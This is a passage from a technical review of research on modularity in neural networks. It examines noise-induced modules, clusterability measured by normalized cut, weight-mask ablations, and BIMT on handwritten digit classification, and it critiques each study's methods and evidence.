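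This may explain why the connection cost improved accuracy on the retina task. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with lower connection costs had fewer weights and biases for evolution to tune. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so having fewer of them helps it less. On two of the formula tasks, BIMT fitted the data less accurately than vanilla training did, so encouraging modularity can reduce accuracy in gradient training.

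## Four independent functions learned with different kinds of noise

Qian and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network on a task whose parts share no inputs or outputs. The retina networks, by contrast, evolved through random mutation, and their left and right detectors had to share an output. Qian's network has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different nonlinear function of its own input (y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂), and so on). They generated the functions at random and drew each input independently from the range −2 to 2. The network is fully connected, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

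The task resembles the independent formulas, but the main experiment puts pressure on the network by adding random noise to its neurons instead of penalizing its connections. The idea came from *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023), which found that networks of logic gates evolve towards modular solutions when they have to compute reliably despite random bit flips.

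### Why mixed solutions are so common

A network can solve this task perfectly while mixing all its inputs, as long as later layers unmix them. Take a linear network that only has to copy two inputs. Its hidden neurons can compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

and its outputs can recover the inputs as x₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ and x₂ = h₂ − h₁. Almost any other four weights in the first layer would work too. The only mixtures that fail are those in which one hidden neuron carries a multiple of the other. To keep the inputs apart, two of the four weights must be exactly zero, so modular solutions are a tiny fraction of all the solutions. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) gives the general rule for deep linear networks: any invertible mixing in one layer can be undone in the next without changing the prediction loss.

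A penalty on squared weights rules out some of these mixtures. The squared weights in this example add up to 14, compared with 4 for separate neurons. But the penalty does not rule out rotated versions of the inputs, such as (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, as in the copying example for the formulas. The inputs can be rotated by any angle, and only multiples of 90° keep them separate.

Nonlinear neurons can pass on mixtures too. Qian and colleagues used the leaky ReLU function φ(z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = 1.1z for every z, a pair of these neurons can carry any mixture without distorting it.

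### Three kinds of noise

During training, each hidden neuron's activity h received random noise with mean zero and variance 0.01 × |h|^α. The exponent α sets how quickly the noise grows with activity. Poisson-like noise (α = 1) imitates biological neurons, whose firing varies more when they fire faster.

| Noise | α | Standard deviation at activity 0.25 | Standard deviation at activity 4 | Modules after training |
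|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | None |
| Additive | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Poisson-like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Four |
| Multiplicative | 2 | 0.025 | 0.4 | Four |

The task was equally separable in all four conditions, so a modular solution was always possible, but training produced one only when the noise grew with activity.

Qian and colleagues counted modules by checking which neurons in a layer receive input from the same sources. They took the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and rescaled them so that their squares added up to 1. To get the similarity of two neurons, they multiplied the two rescaled weights from each source and added up the products. The similarity is 1 if both neurons receive input from the same sources in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no source in common.

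The experimenters used these similarities to calculate a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its eigenvalues are numbers that summarize its structure, and the number of them that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, if two neurons receive only x₁ and two receive only x₂, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If all four neurons receive both inputs equally, they are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Trained networks rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero, so the experimenters sorted the eigenvalues and looked for the largest jump. In the modular networks, the largest jump came after the fourth eigenvalue.

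Noise also makes learning harder. In smaller networks with multiplicative noise, stronger noise produced clearer modules but also a higher test error, even when the noise was switched off for testing. The main experiments used a noise strength near the point where the two effects balanced.

### Noise as a penalty

A short calculation shows why additive noise has so little effect on mixing. Suppose an output adds up the activities h₁, h₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …. If neuron j has noise ηⱼ, the output changes by the sum of all the wⱼηⱼ. Squaring this change gives terms such as w₁²η₁² and cross terms such as 2w₁w₂η₁η₂. The cross terms average zero because the noise in one neuron is independent of the noise in another. The noise therefore adds, on average,

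σ² Σ wⱼ²|hⱼ|^α

to the squared error, where σ is the noise strength. With additive noise, α = 0 and the activity drops out, leaving σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This is an L2 penalty, the usual name for a penalty on squared weights, and rotating the hidden neurons leaves it unchanged. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also analyses additive noise as a penalty and extends the results to multiplicative noise.

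The rotation argument is exact only for linear networks, because rotating the inputs to nonlinear neurons changes what they compute. But Qian and colleagues also trained the nonlinear network with an L2 penalty and no noise, and again found no modules.

When α is greater than zero, the activity of the sending neuron multiplies each squared weight. Qian and colleagues made this a separate penalty, the weighted-activity penalty, by summing wⱼ²|hⱼ|^α over all connections in the network. Training with this penalty and no noise produced the same four modules.

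Two related methods, dropout and a penalty on activity alone, also led to modular solutions. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, which causes a larger disturbance when the neurons are more active, as multiplicative noise does. The penalty on activity alone left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted-activity penalty avoids this because it hardly affects neurons with weak outgoing connections, so they can become active again.

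### Networks that stayed mixed

Multiplicative noise did not always produce modules. When Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to copy its four inputs, this noise left the network densely connected. According to their analysis, if the inputs are independent, average zero and vary equally, the penalty for each hidden neuron is proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. With two inputs, these products add up to 2 whether each neuron carries one input or the two neurons carry the mixtures (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so the noise doesn't favour either arrangement.

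They conclude that nonlinearity and biases are probably essential. However, the control also changed the task, since a linear network can't learn nonlinear functions. The difference could therefore come from the task as well as from the neurons.

Networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons became less modular under the weighted-activity penalty than those with leaky ReLU neurons. Tanh and sigmoid flatten out for large inputs, which weakens the penalty's effect on the incoming weights.

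*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* scores how selectively ablation damages one of two tasks while sparing the other. In the tanh networks whose modules appear only in combinations of neurons, ablating sets of single neurons scored 0.00, but rotating the activity before choosing what to remove raised the score to 0.37. Networks with softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU, scored 0.59 without rotation. The rotated copying network is an extreme case, because reversing the rotation recovers the two inputs exactly.

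### L1 and connection length

Qian and colleagues tested an L1 penalty, but it is still unclear whether it can separate the four functions. The linear copying network stayed non-modular under the penalty. In the deep nonlinear network, the penalty made the connections so sparse that the eigenvalues became unstable. The counting method rescales every neuron's incoming weights to the same total size, so a neuron with almost no input can count as much as a useful one. Ablating groups of neurons would be a better test of the deep network.

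Shi and colleagues provide better evidence that L1 can separate functions in a nonlinear network, although their five arithmetic tasks are related. They measured how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single task. In the deepest hidden block, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty produced less specialization than L1 in the deeper layers.

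Qian and colleagues showed that modules can form without any preference for short connections. They did not test a length-weighted penalty, so their experiment does not show what such a preference would add. Running BIMT on the four functions and comparing it with a plain L1 penalty would show this.

### Mixing the inputs or the outputs

In two further tasks, Qian and colleagues mixed the second and third parts. In the early-mixing task, the network had to combine two inputs before applying the functions:

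y₂ = f₂((x₂ + x₃)/√2) and y₃ = f₃((x₃ − x₂)/√2)

In the late-mixing task, it had to apply the functions first and then combine their results:

y₂ = (f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃))/√2 and y₃ = (f₃(x₃) − f₂(x₂))/√2

The other two functions stayed separate. With the weighted-activity penalty, the network for early mixing had three modules in its first layer, including one that handled both x₂ and x₃, and four in its later layers. The network for late mixing kept four modules until its last layer, where it combined the two results. Each network mixed the signals in a single layer, only where the task required it.

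This is good evidence that the networks learned the modules. The network and the penalty were the same in both tasks, but the number of modules in each layer followed the order of the task's steps. A penalty that always split networks into four would have separated x₂ from x₃ in the first layer of the early-mixing network too, making the task impossible. Still, both tasks contain four separate functions once the right signals are combined, so neither shows what the penalty does when a task has no such division.

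### How much data the division takes

The modules appeared only when the network had enough training examples, and the number it needed grew exponentially with the number of functions. Qian and colleagues' explanation is that, to separate the functions, a network must learn that y₁ does not change when x₂, x₃ or x₄ changes, which requires several examples close together.

Suppose the examples have to fall in the same small box, and the range of each input is m boxes wide. With D inputs there are m^D boxes. If the network needs about βD examples in a box, where β allows for the functions' curvature, the total is about

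βD × m^D

With m = 5 and β = 2, for example, this comes to 100 examples for two functions, 5,000 for four and 6.25 million for eight. A learner given the correct pairing of inputs and outputs would need only about as many examples as one function requires, because each example provides a data point for every function.

A separable task can therefore produce a mixed network simply because the data are too sparse to reveal the division. The benefits of modularity also depend on the amount of data. When the experimenters added multiplicative noise during testing, networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty made smaller errors than those trained with an L2 penalty, but only with about as much training data as it took for modules to appear.

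Building the division into the architecture can reduce the need for data. In another experiment, networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. When the signs differed, a network that first processed each input separately was usually about as accurate as it was on the training region, while a fully connected network was much less accurate. But in two or three of 20 runs, the network with separate parts learned a different function that fitted the training region equally well, so having the right modules did not guarantee that they computed the right functions.

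### When separate neurons use less energy

The theory of Dorrell and colleagues helps explain why activity matters so much in these experiments. In their linear model, for signals of a given strength, the penalty on weights is lowest whenever the network represents the variables in perpendicular directions. Using separate neurons for each variable achieves this, but so does any rotation of that representation. The penalty on activity therefore determines whether each neuron represents one variable or a mixture.

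The extreme combinations that favour separate neurons can occur even when the variables are correlated. In one experiment, a network had to track an animal's position and its distance and direction from a reward. Separate neurons represented position and the reward information as long as the reward appeared in random places in some of the rooms, even if its locations were fixed in most of them. When the locations were fixed in every room, individual neurons represented both. The independent inputs in the four-function task would favour separate neurons, as the formula inputs do.

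Separation becomes harder to predict when the network receives mixtures of the underlying variables. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) derive the exact condition for separation under linear mixtures. They show that mixing can make the best network combine variables it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. In the model used in *Complete or Sparse* (2026), the best encoders recover the underlying variables only up to a linear mixture, and aligning single neurons with single variables also requires nonnegative activity and a limit on energy.

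These results do not extend automatically to nonlinear networks. Whittington and colleagues corrected their earlier theorem after finding a counterexample with two independent variables, each distributed uniformly from −1 to 1. With weights of a fixed total size, the best linear code has an average activity energy of 4/3. A nonlinear code uses only 2/3 by carrying each signal in a pair of neurons, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. The signals are mixtures of the two variables, but pairs that carried the variables separately would also use 2/3, so neither arrangement has an energy advantage.

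The same tie occurs with leaky ReLU neurons and the weighted-activity penalty at α = 2. If one neuron of a pair receives z and the other −z, their squared activities sum to 1.01z², and rotating the signals in two such pairs leaves the total penalty unchanged. A nonlinear network that only had to copy its inputs might therefore stay mixed, like the linear one.

Mixing inputs is probably a greater disadvantage when a network has to learn nonlinear functions. To bend f₁ at a particular value of x₁, the network can use a first-layer neuron that switches on at that value. If the neuron also receives x₂, the bend moves whenever x₂ changes, and other neurons have to cancel the error. Training the leaky ReLU network to copy its inputs under multiplicative noise would show whether the modules depend on the nonlinear functions in the task or only on the nonlinear neurons.

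## Pairs of images that can be processed separately

The networks in the noise experiments received one number for each function they had to learn. A network that classifies pictures receives hundreds of pixel values, and each part of its task may depend on many of them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether a separable task makes networks more modular in this more realistic setting. They did not give the neurons positions or penalize long connections.

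### Two pictures side by side

Filan and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of images of clothing. Each has ten numbered classes. They squeezed pairs of images to half their width and joined them side by side. In the "same" version, both images belong to one class, and the correct answer is that class. In the "different" version, the two classes are unrelated, and the correct answer is the sum of their numbers modulo 10. For example, the answer for a 7 next to a 6 is 3.

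A network can solve the different version by reading each image with its own group of neurons and then combining the results. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan et al., 2021) describes how a single layer of 100 neurons, one for each pair of classes, can combine them. The neuron for 7 and 6 has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on each of two signals, one for a 7 on the left and one for a 6 on the right. It is active only when both signals are on, and it feeds the output for 3. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, so they were large enough for this design.

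Filan and colleagues expected the different version to produce more clustered networks. However, the same version is separable too. If the experimenter picks the two images independently within a class and all classes are equally common, then

log P(class | both images) = log P(class | left) + log P(class | right) + a term that is equal for all classes

The best classifier can therefore score each half separately and add the scores. The versions differ because the "same" version rarely needs both halves, since either image is usually enough to determine the answer. A network that neglects one half or mixes the two early loses little accuracy there. The experiment thus compares two tasks that are not entangled, one that requires reading the images separately and one that only allows it.

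### The normalized cut and shuffled weights

To measure clustering, Filan and colleagues divided each network's neurons into 12 groups and calculated the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight of the connections leaving a group) / (total degree of the group's neurons)

The sum runs over the groups, and a neuron's degree is the sum of the absolute weights of its connections. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of connection weight that leaves a group. An n-cut of 0 means the groups are completely separate, while 12 equal groups chosen at random would have an n-cut of about 11. Finding the best grouping is computationally hard, so the researchers used spectral clustering, which finds a good one from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian.

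When k groups have equal total degree, the modularity score is Q = 1 − 1/k − n-cut/k, so a lower n-cut means a higher Q.

A small example shows why the n-cut needs a control. Take one layer of connections between four inputs and four hidden neurons, and divide the eight neurons into two groups. If all 16 weights are equal, the lowest possible n-cut is 1. Now suppose that eight weights are 1 and eight are 0.1, and that the strong connections form two separate blocks, each with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Every neuron has a degree of 2.2, so each block has a total degree of 8.8. Eight weak connections cross the border, and

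n-cut = 2 × 0.8/8.8 ≈ 0.18

The same 16 weights can also be arranged so that the strong connections form a single ring through all eight neurons. The best division cuts the ring in half, breaking two strong and six weak connections, and gives an n-cut of 2 × 2.6/8.8 ≈ 0.59. The ring has no natural place to cut, but its n-cut is much better than that of the network with equal weights because its weights are uneven.

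Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each trained network 50 times and recalculated the n-cut each time. If a trained network were no different from its shuffles, it would have the lowest of the 51 n-cuts about once in 51 times.

### Results for the paired images

The researchers trained five networks on each task and then pruned them, removing weights until 90% were zero. The n-cuts and test accuracies below are averages for the pruned networks:

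| Task | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 | 99.5% |
| Digits, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 94.0% |
| Clothing, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 | 94.7% |
| Clothing, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 | 72.4% |

Relative to their shuffles, the networks for the different version were more clustered than those for the same version with both kinds of image. For digits, the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles was 0.72 in the different version and 0.11 in the same version. The effect was much weaker for clothing, where the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35. The n-cut was lower in the different version for digits but higher for clothing, so requiring two readings did not consistently increase clustering in absolute terms. The pattern was the same before pruning.

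Even the networks that were most clustered relative to their shuffled versions were far from splitting into separate parts. In the different version with digits, on average about 70% of a group's connection weight went to other groups, compared with 77% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes networks trained on single images as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

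Hod and colleagues provide better evidence that the groups did different jobs. They grouped the first-layer neurons of networks trained on the different version with digits, and made a picture for each group showing how strongly its neurons' activity correlated with each pixel. Almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of the same size were less selective. Hod and colleagues show this in pictures and give no percentage, but it suggests that the networks had learned the division between the images through ordinary training, at least in the first layer.

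### Clustering without a division in the task

A network can be more clustered than its shuffles even when its task has no parts. Filan and colleagues generated 3,000 images of random pixels, gave them random labels and trained ten networks to memorize them. After pruning, each network was more clustered than all of its shuffles. The average gap was 0.41, the same as for the different version with clothing. Because the labels were random, the task had no left and right sub-questions for the clustering to reflect.

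Training alone did not produce the clustering either. Networks trained on 60,000 random images learned nothing, and their n-cuts were nearly the same as those of their shuffled versions (9.34 and 9.33). Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning, including memorization. Different groups of neurons may have memorized different images, but the experiment did not test this.

For digits, dropout changed the gap about as much as the choice of paired task did. Dropout raised the gap from 0.30 to 0.90 in pruned networks trained on single digits. For paired digits, the gap was 0.11 in the "same" version of the task and 0.72 in the "different" version.

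An L1 penalty had the opposite effect in the same comparison. Single-digit networks trained with it had an average n-cut of 10.06 after pruning, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.72. Pruning probably left so few weights that shuffling broke the networks into disconnected pieces, which score very well on the n-cut. If so, the shuffled networks were a poor baseline here, and shuffling could be a poor baseline for BIMT's modularity scores too.

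### Images in separate channels

Filan and colleagues repeated the comparison with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A filter that detects a curve on the left also detects it on the right, so placing two images side by side does little to make the network use separate filters for each. The researchers instead supplied the images as two channels, like the colour channels of a photograph, and treated each hidden-layer channel as a neuron.

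In all four comparisons (digits and clothing, before and after pruning), the different version had a lower n-cut than the same version and was more clustered relative to its shuffles. The effect was therefore more consistent in direction than with side-by-side images, but it was small. For unpruned networks trained on clothing, the n-cut was 10.52 in the different version and 10.70 in the same version, compared with 10.57 and 10.70 for their shuffles. Only 4 of the 20 networks for the different version were more clustered than all their shuffles, and none of the 20 for the same version was.

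The analysis left out the input channels and the final fully connected layers, so it could detect groups of filters but could not show whether each group took input from only one of the images.

### Many polynomials and mixed data sets

Another experiment used a task much like the formulas with shared features. The network received two random numbers, x and y, and had 512 outputs. Each output was a different sum of terms chosen from the nine terms 1, x, y, xy, x², y², x²y, xy² and x²y². Filan and colleagues thought the network might calculate these terms fairly independently and combine them at the end.

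All the networks trained without a weight penalty were more clustered than their shuffles. After pruning, their average n-cut was 8.01, against 9.30 for the shuffles, a larger gap than for any of the paired images. With an L1 penalty, the pruned networks scored 6.67 and their shuffles 8.47, so the penalty did not always make networks less clustered than their shuffles.

It is unclear whether these groups correspond to the terms. Each of the eight non-constant terms appears in 256 outputs, so a network with one neuron per term needs 2,048 connections to the outputs. Each output neuron can belong to only one group. If each group contained one term, at most 510 of these connections, about a quarter, could stay inside a group, and the rest would run between groups. The clustering must therefore come from elsewhere in the network or from a solution that doesn't calculate the terms separately.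 There was also no matched task without shared terms.

Filan and colleagues used mixed data sets to test whether networks form modules for different kinds of input. They combined MNIST with images of vertical white lines, which the network had to count. In one mixture, both kinds of image could belong to any of the ten classes. In the other, classes 0 to 4 contained only lines and classes 5 to 9 only digits. They expected that if separate modules handled the two kinds of image, networks trained on a mixture would have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either source alone.

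| Training data | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| Lines only | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Mixed, shared classes | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Mixed, separate classes | 8.26 | 7.78 |

The mixtures fell between the two sources, and giving each kind of image its own classes made the networks less clustered. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. With dropout, networks trained on lines alone had a test accuracy of 30%, so they had not learned to count lines reliably. The network also receives only one image at a time, unlike in the paired-image task, so it never has to process two things in parallel.

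### Finding sub-tasks with weight masks

Measures like the n-cut group neurons by their connections, but two computations can pass through the same neurons while using different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for such computations in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They trained a network in the usual way, froze its weights and chose one of its sub-tasks. They then learned a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero, that preserved performance on the sub-task while keeping as few weights as possible. Inverting the mask ablates the network by removing exactly the weights that the mask had kept.

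In one task, the network calculated two sums modulo 100, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. In another, it either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra input indicating which to perform. The feed-forward networks performed both tasks almost perfectly before any weights were removed.

| Task | Weights removed | Accuracy on that part | Accuracy on the other part |
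|---|---|---|---|
| Two sums | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Two sums | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| Addition or multiplication | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Addition or multiplication | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |

The two sums used largely separate weights, although they are the same operation and could have shared one set of hidden weights. The network received only one pair of numbers at a time, so the sums never needed the same neurons at the same time. Addition and multiplication were much harder to separate. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

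These results suggest that ordinary training can divide a network to match its task, even without a penalty on connections. Patil and colleagues had found no significant sign of a similar division in the path strengths of their deeper networks, so masking may reveal divisions that are not apparent from connection strengths.

Part of the result comes from the inputs and outputs, whose connections are separate from the start. Csordás and colleagues also inverted the mask only in the hidden layers, keeping the weights needed for the full task elsewhere. Removing the first sum's weights this way reduced accuracy to 7% on the first sum and 62% on the second. The hidden layers were therefore partly specialized, but the two sums were much less cleanly separated there. When the input and output layers were instead left untouched, accuracy on both sums stayed at around 90%. The hidden layers contained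 alternative routes to the answer, so the weights a mask identifies are sufficient for a sub-task but may not be the only ones that can perform it.

### Two modules built in advance

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built modules into neural networks and tested whether they specialized. Their main network had two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module was fully connected internally and received one handwritten digit. There were 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules, and the researchers varied p, the fraction that were present.

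The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. To balance the task, Béna and Goodman trained the network on this rule and its reverse. Each module could recognize its own digit and then needed only one bit of information from the other module, namely whether that module's digit was odd.

With equal modules, a share 1/(1 + p) of the connections lies inside the modules, and chance would put half of them there. The modularity score is therefore

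Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

| Connections in each direction | Share of those possible | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 0 |
| 69 | 11% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity, ablated each module in turn, and checked whether a module's activity depended more on one digit than on the other. The scores run from 0 (no specialization) to 1 (complete specialization). For example, if the classifiers identify a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, and guessing would be right 10% of the time, these accuracies become 0.94 and 0.50 after adjusting for chance. The module's score is the difference, 0.44.

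Specialization was weak by all three measures even when Q was above 0.4. The measures rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5, when very few connections between the modules remained. In this network, both modules could still process both digits even when the wiring looked very clearly divided.

One likely reason is that Q counts connections without measuring how much information they carry. A single connection transmits a number at every time step, which could in principle identify a digit, but the task requires sending only one bit. Training did not discourage the modules from sending more. A penalty on connections might discourage this, so networks trained with BIMT could specialize at a lower Q than these networks did. Still, as on the retina task, a high Q is poor evidence of functional modules.

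Specialization depended on the task as well as the wiring. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal, the modules specialized less, because one digit then revealed a lot about the other. Modules specialized more when they read letters from two different sets. Neither change altered the available connections, so the differences in specialization came from the data, as one would expect if specialization follows divisions in the task.

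When both modules received both digits, they specialized much less, and the degree of specialization depended mainly on module size. The modules divided the work when they became too small for either one to recognize both digits. Csordás and colleagues found a different effect of size. Underfitting networks tended to share more weights between sub-tasks. Although the two studies measured different things, their results make it unsafe to assume that a smaller network is always more modular.

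A separable task is also not always enough to make two groups of neurons specialize. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels. Their neurons responded to both channels unless training also minimized the mutual information between two predefined groups of neurons. Mutual information measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the activity of the other.

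## Handwritten digit classification

Classifying a single handwritten digit has no known division into parts, unlike the paired-image task, in which the digits themselves were the parts. Each MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the network has to choose one of ten classes. The classes share many strokes. For example, a 3, a 5 and an 8 all have a curve at the lower right, so a neuron that detects this curve is useful for all three.

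The ten outputs are too closely linked to be clearly separate sub-tasks, since an image that is a 3 can't be any of the other nine digits. A network could also divide its work by stroke, with some neurons for loops and others for straight lines, or by region of the image. Researchers have not agreed on which of these divisions a modular digit classifier should follow, so they can't check its modules against a known answer as they could with the formulas.

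### A network in three dimensions

For this task, Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons of each layer in a flat grid instead of a line and stacked the grids. The pixels kept their places in the image, while the hidden and output neurons could swap. The network had three layers of connections. Training minimized squared error for 40,000 steps, and λ rose in four equal stages from 0.001 to 0.3.

Averaged over five seeds, test accuracy was 98.5% with vanilla training, 98.4% with an L1 penalty and 98.2% with BIMT. BIMT misclassified about 30 more of MNIST's 10,000 test images than vanilla training did, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. BIMT raised the modularity score, but only to 0.24, less than on most of the other tasks.

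Fixing the pixels in place gives the training method information that it did not have in the formula tasks. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same stroke, and the penalty favours hidden neurons connected to neighbouring pixels. This preference is strong. If each grid is 2 wide in both directions and layers are 0.5 apart, as in the arithmetic tasks, a connection between opposite corners has length 4.5, while a vertical one has length 0.5. A compact patch of pixels feeding one neuron could therefore reflect the shapes of digits, the layout or both.

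Applying one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image would help to separate the effect of the images from that of the spatial penalty. Apart from the random starting weights, this makes no difference to vanilla training or a plain L1 penalty. With BIMT, reading a whole stroke would require long connections, which are penalized more. If the network kept similar features despite the larger penalty, the features would come mainly from the images. Clune and colleagues used this kind of control on the retina task, but Liu and colleagues did not report one for digits.

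### What BIMT changed

The most visible change during training was at the edge of the image, where the network lost its connections to pixels that are always zero. The gradient of the prediction loss for a first-layer weight is the pixel's value times an error signal, so it is always zero for these pixels. Only the penalty changes their weights, and it steadily shrinks them. A plain L1 penalty would do the same, while training without a penalty would leave the weights at their random starting values. The pruning shows which pixels are useless, but it doesn't divide the useful ones into groups.

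Liu and colleagues added up the absolute incoming weights of each first-layer neuron to see what the layer had learned, and found 38 neurons with large totals. They plotted each of these neurons' weights as an image. The images looked more complex than edge detectors and resembled features from the middle and later layers of convolutional networks. These neurons are probably useful for recognizing digits, since the network classifies well with so few strong connections. But the list doesn't show which features work together. The number of neurons found also depends on the strength of the penalty and on what counts as a large total.

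The signs of the weights are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive, and suggest that the network works by "pattern mismatching". For example, a hidden neuron might be active by default and switch off when the top half of the image contains a loop. A positive connection from this neuron to the output for 1 would make the absence of a loop count in favour of a 1.

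However, the preprint's appendix contradicts itself about these signs. It first repeats the description above, then describes a plot of the ranked weights as showing mostly positive weights in the middle layer and mostly negative ones in the last, so one description must be wrong. Either way, the penalty can't directly favour one sign, because it uses absolute weights, and Liu and colleagues say they do not know what causes the imbalance. An imbalance across a whole layer also gives no information about groups within it.

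The outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two digits. This is plausible, because swaps bring outputs together when they draw on hidden neurons in the same area, but it could easily be a coincidence. If the outputs are in a row, any given pair of digits will be neighbours by chance in one network out of five. Other pairs also look alike, such as 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 6. Including 1 and 7, chance alone would put at least one of these four pairs side by side about 57% of the time. Even if the placement does reflect similarity, it suggests that the two digits share features rather than having separate modules.

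Liu and colleagues ablated parts of the networks in the addition and two-moons experiments but not in the digit experiment, so it is unknown whether any region of the digit network is needed for a particular digit or stroke. The experiment shows that BIMT can simplify an image classifier with little loss of accuracy, but it does not identify a functional module.

### Searching for circles and straight lines

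Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for two circuits in digit networks trained with the settings of Liu and colleagues. A circuit is a small set of neurons that carries out a particular job. One circuit was supposed to detect circles and the other straight lines.

The search used activation patching. To look for a circle detector, Nainani gave the network an 8, which has closed loops, and a 3, which has none. Nainani then copied the activity of one neuron from the run with the 8 into the run with the 3 and recalculated the output. If the output moved closer to the one for the 8, the neuron probably helps to tell the two digits apart. Nainani repeated this for every neuron and kept the best few in each layer as the circuit. The search for circles also used 5 and 6, and the search for straight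 lines used pairs such as 9 and 4.

Nainani then used the logit difference to compare each circuit's output with the full network's. Logits are output values before they are converted into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the distance between the two lists of ten logits. A low value means the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour well.

| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Sparsity of circle circuit |
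|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% |
| L1 with distance penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% |
| Vanilla | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |

All four penalized networks had far lower logit differences than the vanilla network. For circles, BIMT's difference was also clearly lower than plain L1's, but for lines the two were almost equal and their intervals overlapped.

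Nainani trained one network per method and calculated the 95% intervals from 50 samples of 500 images. The intervals therefore include the variation between samples of images but not the variation between networks trained with the same method, so they are too narrow for comparing training methods.

The table gives a rough indication of that second kind of variation. Because swaps without a distance penalty only rearrange a network, "L1 only" and "L1 with swaps" are in effect two runs of the same method. Their results differ by 0.39 for circles and 0.31 for lines, in opposite directions. BIMT leads plain L1 by 1.07 for circles, well above this variation, and by 0.05 for lines, well below it. Its lead of 0.52 over L1 with the distance penalty is less certain. Two runs are too few for a firm estimate, but training each network five times would give one.

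Sparsity could explain much of the advantage. If a network has few active neurons, the best few in each layer include most of the active ones, so the circuit will resemble the full network whether or not the neurons form modules. The penalties may also have differed in overall strength, as they may have for the formulas. With A = 0, every connection in the L1 network would have length 0.5, while the average in the BIMT layout would be about 1.8. The comparison would be fairer if λ for L1 were raised until both networks were equally sparse.

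The practical gains were small. On images of 3s and 8s, the BIMT circuit was 97.04% accurate and the L1 circuit 96.08%. Finding the circle circuit took 93.8 seconds in the BIMT network, 94.3 in the L1 network and 95.4 in the vanilla network.

The logit differences are also large in absolute terms. If the training targets were 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest, as is common with squared error, perfect outputs for two different digits would be √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A difference of 1.27 is nearly that large. The circuit can still be accurate because accuracy depends only on which output is highest.

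It is also unclear whether the circuits detect circles and lines. Adding strokes on the left turns a 3 into an 8, and adding a stroke at the lower left turns a 5 into a 6. A neuron that responds to ink at the lower left could therefore pass the test on both pairs without detecting closed loops. Nainani expected a circle detector to respond to 0, 6, 8 and 9. The 9 would be the most informative test, because it has a loop but usually no ink at the lower left. The line test has a similar problem, since a 9 often has a straight stem and differs from a 4 mainly at the top.

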